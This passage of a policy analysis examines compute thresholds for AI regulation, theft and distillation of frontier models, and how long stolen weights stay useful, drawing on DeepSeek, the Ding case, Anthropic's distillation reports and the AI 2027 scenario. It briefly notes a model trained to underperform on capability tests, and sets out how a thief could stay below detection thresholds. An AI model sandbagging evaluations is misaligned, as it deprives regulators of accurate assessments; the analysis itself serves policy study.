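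A run below the legal line may still be easy to see. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year takes about 10,700 H100s and 15 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection becomes reliable at 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide 5,000 H100s, which could perform 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. To match the original model on those chips, a thief would need methods 2.1 years newer at the slowest rate in the table, or 7 months newer at the fastest.

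### DeepSeek's training compute

DeepSeek has trained highly capable models far below the legal thresholds, and nobody has shown that it stole a training method to do so. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the total is

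6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American states'. It is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. V3 generally outperformed GPT-4. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, and MIRI puts the combined total at about 4 × 10²⁴. Of the three thresholds in the table, only MIRI's would cover either model.

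Outsiders can't confirm DeepSeek's figures, but the figures are consistent with one another. They imply 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, close to the rate that Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100. DeepSeek acknowledges that the total excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Someone who stole the methods could also skip much of that work.

R1 also suggests that a secret method may not stay exclusive for long. OpenAI kept the training method for its reasoning model o1 secret, but DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1 was previewed and then published much of how it had trained R1. A state that can wait a few months may not need to steal a method. However, American agencies allege that DeepSeek has been harvesting the outputs of American models since about the time V3 appeared, so efficient methods may not fully explain the low compute figures.

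### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known criminal case over AI methods concerns Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment alleged more than 1,000 files. While still at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models.

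A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Justice Department said the evidence showed that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, disagreed and acquitted him of espionage in August. Chhabria found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison. He must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine reported as $25,000 by Business Today and as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

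Ding's files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but they didn't contain a model's weights. Such knowledge wouldn't reduce the number of operations a model needs, so a law that counts FLOP would treat the thief's run like any other. But inspectors who work out the FLOP from chip-hours could underestimate it. Suppose better software raised an H100 from 30% of its peak speed to 45%. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 63 million chip-hours instead of 94 million, and inspectors who still assumed 30% would estimate it at 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

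The case also shows that limiting outgoing data does little to protect methods. A trillion weights take up a terabyte or more, but a thousand documents make an upload of ordinary size, and an engineer can memorize the most important ideas and take them to a new job.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model, is the form of partial theft with the most public evidence, although most of it comes from companies that say they are victims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

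In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Alibaba's operators used almost 25,000 accounts to have 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Anthropic's letter, as reported in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a much higher count for a longer, overlapping period and also lists other Chinese companies.

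| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic says most of these companies wanted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer, which are valuable for training. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to help build training environments and research new network designs. That may give a competitor better methods even if it takes none of Anthropic's.

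The American government has largely endorsed the companies' account. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies memorandum NSTM-4 on "adversarial distillation". He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he promised to share intelligence with the companies, work with them on countermeasures and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable.

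The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA followed on 8 September with a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies say the companies have collected billions of tokens since late 2024. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies also think the Chinese government is "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directs them.

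China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called Kratsios's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times presented the Chinese case in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away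 the ladder". Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude's conversations for training.

No independent body has published server logs or training data that would settle the matter, as IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out. The companies' denials are also weak. Several have said nothing in public, and calling distillation standard practice doesn't explain the thousands of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges.

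### How much capability distillation transfers

Kratsios wrote that models from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times, but he said they can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic goes further in its report, saying it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says a distilled model can acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The report does not include the size of the gains or the experiments.

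DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 provides a better measurement, with R1 as the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 800,000 examples produced with R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The same Qwen model reached only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers on practice problems. So a few hundred thousand good examples can transfer much of a narrow skill, and Alibaba's alleged harvest was almost 190 times as large. But mathematics is unusually well suited to this method, because a developer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show that a student would come as close to its teacher on long, open-ended work.

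The training itself takes very little compute. If each of the 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 useful tokens, training a model with 50 billion active weights on all of them once would take about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in 17 days. That addition is too small to trigger any threshold discussed here. The compute that produced the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total, so a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have skills that its teacher's developer needed a hundred times more compute to produce.

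The student still needs a capable model to start from, which most Chinese developers get from a large training run of their own. Sources disagree about how much distillation adds to that. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation is widespread, which is consistent with both views.

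In distillation, unlike the theft of a method, the victim answers every query and can look for patterns in them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced data harvesting by 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK say that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's models, so one company's defences may mostly shift distillation to other companies. Governments have fewer tools. Current export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In April, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against the companies responsible (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

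### Lower thresholds

The simplest response to more efficient training is to lower the compute threshold. Moving it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would mean a thief needed another tenfold gain in efficiency to stay below it. That gain would take 2.1 years if training efficiency triples each year, but only 7 months if it grows 60-fold each year.

Honest developers would bear most of the burden of a lower threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025, and at 10²⁴ a law would reach many companies and research groups that are far from the frontier. Legislators can reduce the burden by applying the heavier duties only to companies with large revenues, as the American states do, but a small company with stolen methods would then escape them.

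Detection is the greater problem for a treaty. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes about 3,900 H100s and 5 megawatts, and one of 10²⁴ takes a tenth of that. Inspectors would be enforcing a threshold at sites too small for satellites to find reliably, so they would depend much more on chip registers and informants.

### Thresholds that fall over time

A fixed threshold loses its meaning as training methods improve. A law or treaty could lower it each year by the estimated rate of progress, but nobody knows that rate. The next table starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also gives the number of H100s that could perform the permitted operations in 100 days after three years of reductions.

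| Fall per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 180 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 9 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | Less than 1 |

The schedule is demanding but enforceable at 3 times a year, but at 60 times a single server would exceed the limit within days, and inspectors would have to regulate computing in general. Gundlach's results suggest that progress at such small scales is much slower than the headline rates, so the lower rows probably exaggerate how far a threshold would need to fall. A government that followed those rows would burden thousands of harmless users.

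A schedule based on public research would also leave the threshold too high to catch a thief whose stolen methods are ahead of that research. Regulators could allow a margin for this by asking developers to report confidentially how much their efficiency has improved. If efficiency tripled every year and the best secret methods were a year ahead of public ones, the threshold would have to be a third as high. But a spy who obtained the reports would learn which companies' methods were most worth stealing, so the agency that held the reports would become a target itself.

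Whether the threshold should fall depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler use compute to pick out the few developers at the frontier, and because frontier runs keep growing, a regulator with that aim might raise the threshold. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger needs a threshold that falls. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better training methods to slow this fall. Governments would then have to police what scientists study and publish, and methods that developers had already discovered could still be stolen.

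### Tests of capability

A regulator could instead test what a model can do, regardless of how much compute its training used. A distilled or unusually efficient model would then get the same scrutiny as one trained with far more compute. This works best for models that a company publishes or sells, including those of the Chinese companies in the advisory, since anyone can download or query them.

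Testing a model costs more than checking its training compute. Evaluators need specialists in fields such as biology and hacking, enough compute to let the model work at length, and new questions whenever models master the old ones. A model may also score poorly because the testers didn't find the best way to use it, or because its developer trained it to do badly on the test. If regulators tested every model, the expense would fall on thousands of small developers, so regulators would need a cheap way to decide which ones to test. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but a thief who trains efficiently could again stay below the threshold. Testing a small sample of models below the threshold, or any model whose public scores are surprisingly high for its declared compute, would catch some of these thieves' models at a moderate cost.

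The tests also come late. A threshold can give a regulator months of notice, but the regulator can't test a model until it can answer questions. By then a thief has finished training and has weights to copy.

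## How long stolen weights stay valuable

Some people might argue that theft won't matter much for long, because a stolen model doesn't improve while its owner trains a successor. On this view, other developers will soon sell or give away something as good, and the thief will lose its advantage unless it conducts a large training run, which outsiders could detect.

How reassuring this is depends on how many months a stolen copy stays ahead and whether the thief needs a model near the frontier.

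### How fast the frontier moves

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year.

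Models don't hold first place for long. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some beat the previous leader by less than the uncertainty in the scores, so counting only clear improvements would make several leads longer.

Stolen weights stop giving a thief an advantage once anyone can download an equally good model. Until then, the thief loses little if another model scores a point higher than its copy. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were 8 points behind the frontier on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI puts this lag at four months if an open model catches up once the older leader is no longer clearly better, and at six months if the open model has to score higher. A Chinese thief could also compare its copy with the best models made in China,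 which Epoch AI finds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

### One theft

Suppose a state copied the weights of GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released it. The scores in the table are real, and the copy's score stays at 155.1 throughout.

| Date | Best model | Best open model | Copy's distance from the best | Copy's lead over open models |
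|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| 16 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | GLM-5.2, 152.0 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 7.4 | −2.3 |

The copy lost first place after eight weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The copy stayed ahead of every open model for seven months, until the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counts as open. This matches the averages, since a frontier that rises 14 points a year covers an 8-point gap in about seven months. On the more lenient test, GLM-5.2 might already have counted as level with the copy in June.

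The real gap may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks suggest. If the post is right, a stolen copy could stay ahead of open models for more than a year. Companies also hold back some of their best models, and a thief who took one of those would start further ahead.

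### A theft every six months

Suppose the same state also stole Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. By then, the first model it stole was 6.6 points behind the frontier but still 4.1 points ahead of the best open model. The second theft would bring the state level with the frontier again. When Kimi K3 overtook the first stolen model in July, Claude Fable 5 would be about 5 points ahead of Kimi K3.

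A thief who steals the best model every T months has a copy that is T/2 months old on average. At an improvement rate of 14 points a year, stealing every six months would leave the thief 3.5 points behind on average, less than half as far behind as the open models, without having to train anything. Stealing once a year would leave the thief 7 points behind on average, which is hardly better than downloading an open model.

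These figures assume that every attempt succeeds. If the thief tries every six months and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average age of its newest copy is

3(2 − p)/p months.

With an even chance of success, the thief's model is on average nine months old and 10.5 points behind the frontier. The thief would do better than the open models on average only if the chance of success were above about 0.6. Owners can therefore remove much of the benefit without stopping every attempt. But the thief would still have a current model some of the time, and could use open models in between.

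A company that detects a theft will probably tighten its security, making the next one harder. The thief might then turn to another company. On the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's best model was less than a point behind it, a gap of about three weeks of progress. A repeat thief would therefore lose little from one company's improved security if its rivals were easier to rob.

### Capabilities that remain dangerous

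A weapons team needs a model that is good enough for its particular problem, and that model may not be the best in the world. Likewise, a stolen model that can find a flaw in a program can still find that flaw a year later, unless somebody has fixed it.

Open models show that a model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two studies of GLM-5.3 from October 2026. One found that its hacking ability matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The other found that it could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that a browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

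Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare these defences. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute estimates the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

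If someone stole the weights on the day of release, defenders would have none of this time to prepare against the thief. The copy would be most useful in its first few months, before defenders had used the same model to check their software. Its value would then fall as they fixed the flaws it could find, though some organisations take years to install updates. A copy might also stay useful longer in one field than its overall score suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model from April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities.

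Time gives less protection against biological weapons, because governments can't fix a population's vulnerability to a new disease with a software update. A stolen model that can help make such a weapon remains just as useful for that purpose after a better model is released.

Once open models have the same capability as the stolen model, the theft no longer gives the thief an advantage, but only because everyone else has the capability too. The argument that stolen weights lose their value as they age is therefore weakest when a state wants one particular dangerous capability.

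### Further training from a stolen model

A thief can also improve the copy by training it further. DeepSeek did this with its own V3 to make R1, and the results suggest how much a thief might gain. V3 scored 133.1 on the index, and the May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.0. The frontier usually advances that much in about seven and a half months. By Epoch's estimates, the further training took about a fifth as much compute as training V3.

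A thief probably couldn't repeat this with a frontier model from 2026. DeepSeek's gain came largely from teaching V3 to reason at length before answering, and the stolen model's owner would already have done that. The thief would have to find some other improvement, without the staff who know what the owner has tried.

Further training on this scale might also be visible. For a model the size of Grok 4, a fifth of the original training compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy about 39,000 H100s for 100 days. A run that size is too large for a small hidden site, but the data centre at Horinger could do it in about seven weeks without looking unusual.

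With further training, the thief could therefore slow the copy's loss of value considerably without repeating the original training run. Keeping up with the owner for years would be harder, because the owner can apply the same kind of further training to a newer and better model.

### Stolen models and AI research

A stolen model that speeds up AI research could help the thief build its successor. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes this speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

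The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. A multiplier of m therefore multiplies the overall pace by (1 + m)/2. A multiplier of 1.5 makes AI progress 25% faster, and a multiplier of 3 makes it twice as fast.

The public evidence from 2026 doesn't show the larger kind of jump. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the top score on the index rose at about 15 points a year, close to its earlier trend. No model in Epoch AI's data had passed Claude Fable 5 by mid-August. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace. But the index covers only models with enough public test results, and AI assistance might be helping while the remaining problems get harder. Even so, a state that stole a model in 2026 probably couldn't expect it to transform its research programme.

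The owner of stolen weights still has the model, and has usually had it for longer and has more chips to run it on. Theft can therefore remove the owner's research advantage over the thief without putting the thief ahead.

### The compute gap between the United States and China

China, the most likely thief in most of these discussions, has a severe shortage of chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents, and that their share had been falling.

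Chinese companies can use more chips than they own, because they also rent chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The American rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 is meant to restrict such rentals.

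The national totals may also overstate the advantage of any one American company. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use only a small part of the world's AI compute. If the Chinese government put half of the country's chips into one project, that project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents and could be competing with a single company rather than with the whole American stock of chips.

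Still, a shortage of chips for experiments would limit what a stolen research model could do. Suppose AI does all the thinking and programming ten times as fast but can't speed up the experiments. If experiments originally took half of the researchers' time, research would go 1.8 times as fast overall. If a chip shortage raised that share to 80%, research would go only 1.2 times as fast. A better model might choose its experiments more carefully, so the shortage could slow research less than this.

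### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario with invented companies, depicts how a thief short of chips might behave. It is based on its authors' forecasts, and they thought events in 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than described.

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, more than twice the share Epoch estimates for the end of 2025. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. The Chinese government brings its AI researchers together and starts building an enormous data centre beside a nuclear power station.

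Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders can steal the current model, Agent-1, which would speed up their research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better one and risk losing their chance. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

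Waiting makes sense for a thief who expects only one opportunity. If both sides advance at the same pace, a theft gains the thief about the same number of months whenever it happens. But a later model may be able to do things an earlier one couldn't, such as run much of a research programme.

OpenBrain detects the theft the same morning and tells the White House. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI compute to the new site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. The US identifies the thief from the theft itself but still can't stop China from using the model.

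The stolen copy also starts to become outdated immediately, because OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously and updates its weights every day. By March, OpenBrain has three huge data centres running copies of Agent-2 to produce training data and two more updating the weights. Its researchers have also made the breakthroughs behind Agent-3. Meanwhile, DeepCent has been struggling to get the stolen model running efficiently.

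AI Futures Project's later work keeps both the theft and the chip shortage. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* again has DeepCent more than six months behind when China steals Agent-2. *Why America Wins* argues that China can't make enough chips of its own to matter by 2027, partly because Huawei's best chips depend on wafers from TSMC. The scenario makes a plausible case that a thief with few chips would want a model mainly to speed up its own research, and would have trouble using it as fully as its owner could, though it doesn't show that a real theft would happen this way.

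### A treaty that halts training

All these estimates of ageing assume that developers keep training better models. If a treaty stopped them, no newer model would surpass a stolen copy of the best one, and open models would stop catching up. If a treaty had stopped training in mid-August 2026, the gap of about 5 points between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 would have lasted as long as the treaty did.

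During the ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a thief would need to succeed only once. One theft of the best permitted model could be worth as much as 20 thefts at six-month intervals. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of success each year. If the frontier keeps moving and a stolen copy stays ahead of open models for seven months, the thief will have a copy that is still ahead only about 6% of the time. During a complete halt, the chance that the thief has one rises every year and reaches 65% after ten years.

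A halt would also give defenders years to fix the flaws that existing models can find and to prepare for other kinds of attack. Companies would no longer be producing new models and could concentrate on guarding the existing ones, so the yearly chance of a theft might fall well below 10%. But better guarding would do nothing about copies already stolen.

A halt to AI training would make the thief's own research more dangerous, because its rivals would no longer be improving their models. A thief with few chips might otherwise never catch up with the owner, but during a halt even slow progress would put it ahead. If it secretly improved a stolen frontier model by 3.5 points a year, a quarter of the usual pace, it would be 7 points ahead of everyone else after two years. A treaty would therefore have to restrict further training of existing models as well as new training runs, and inspectors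 would have to detect runs much smaller than the ones that produced the original weights.
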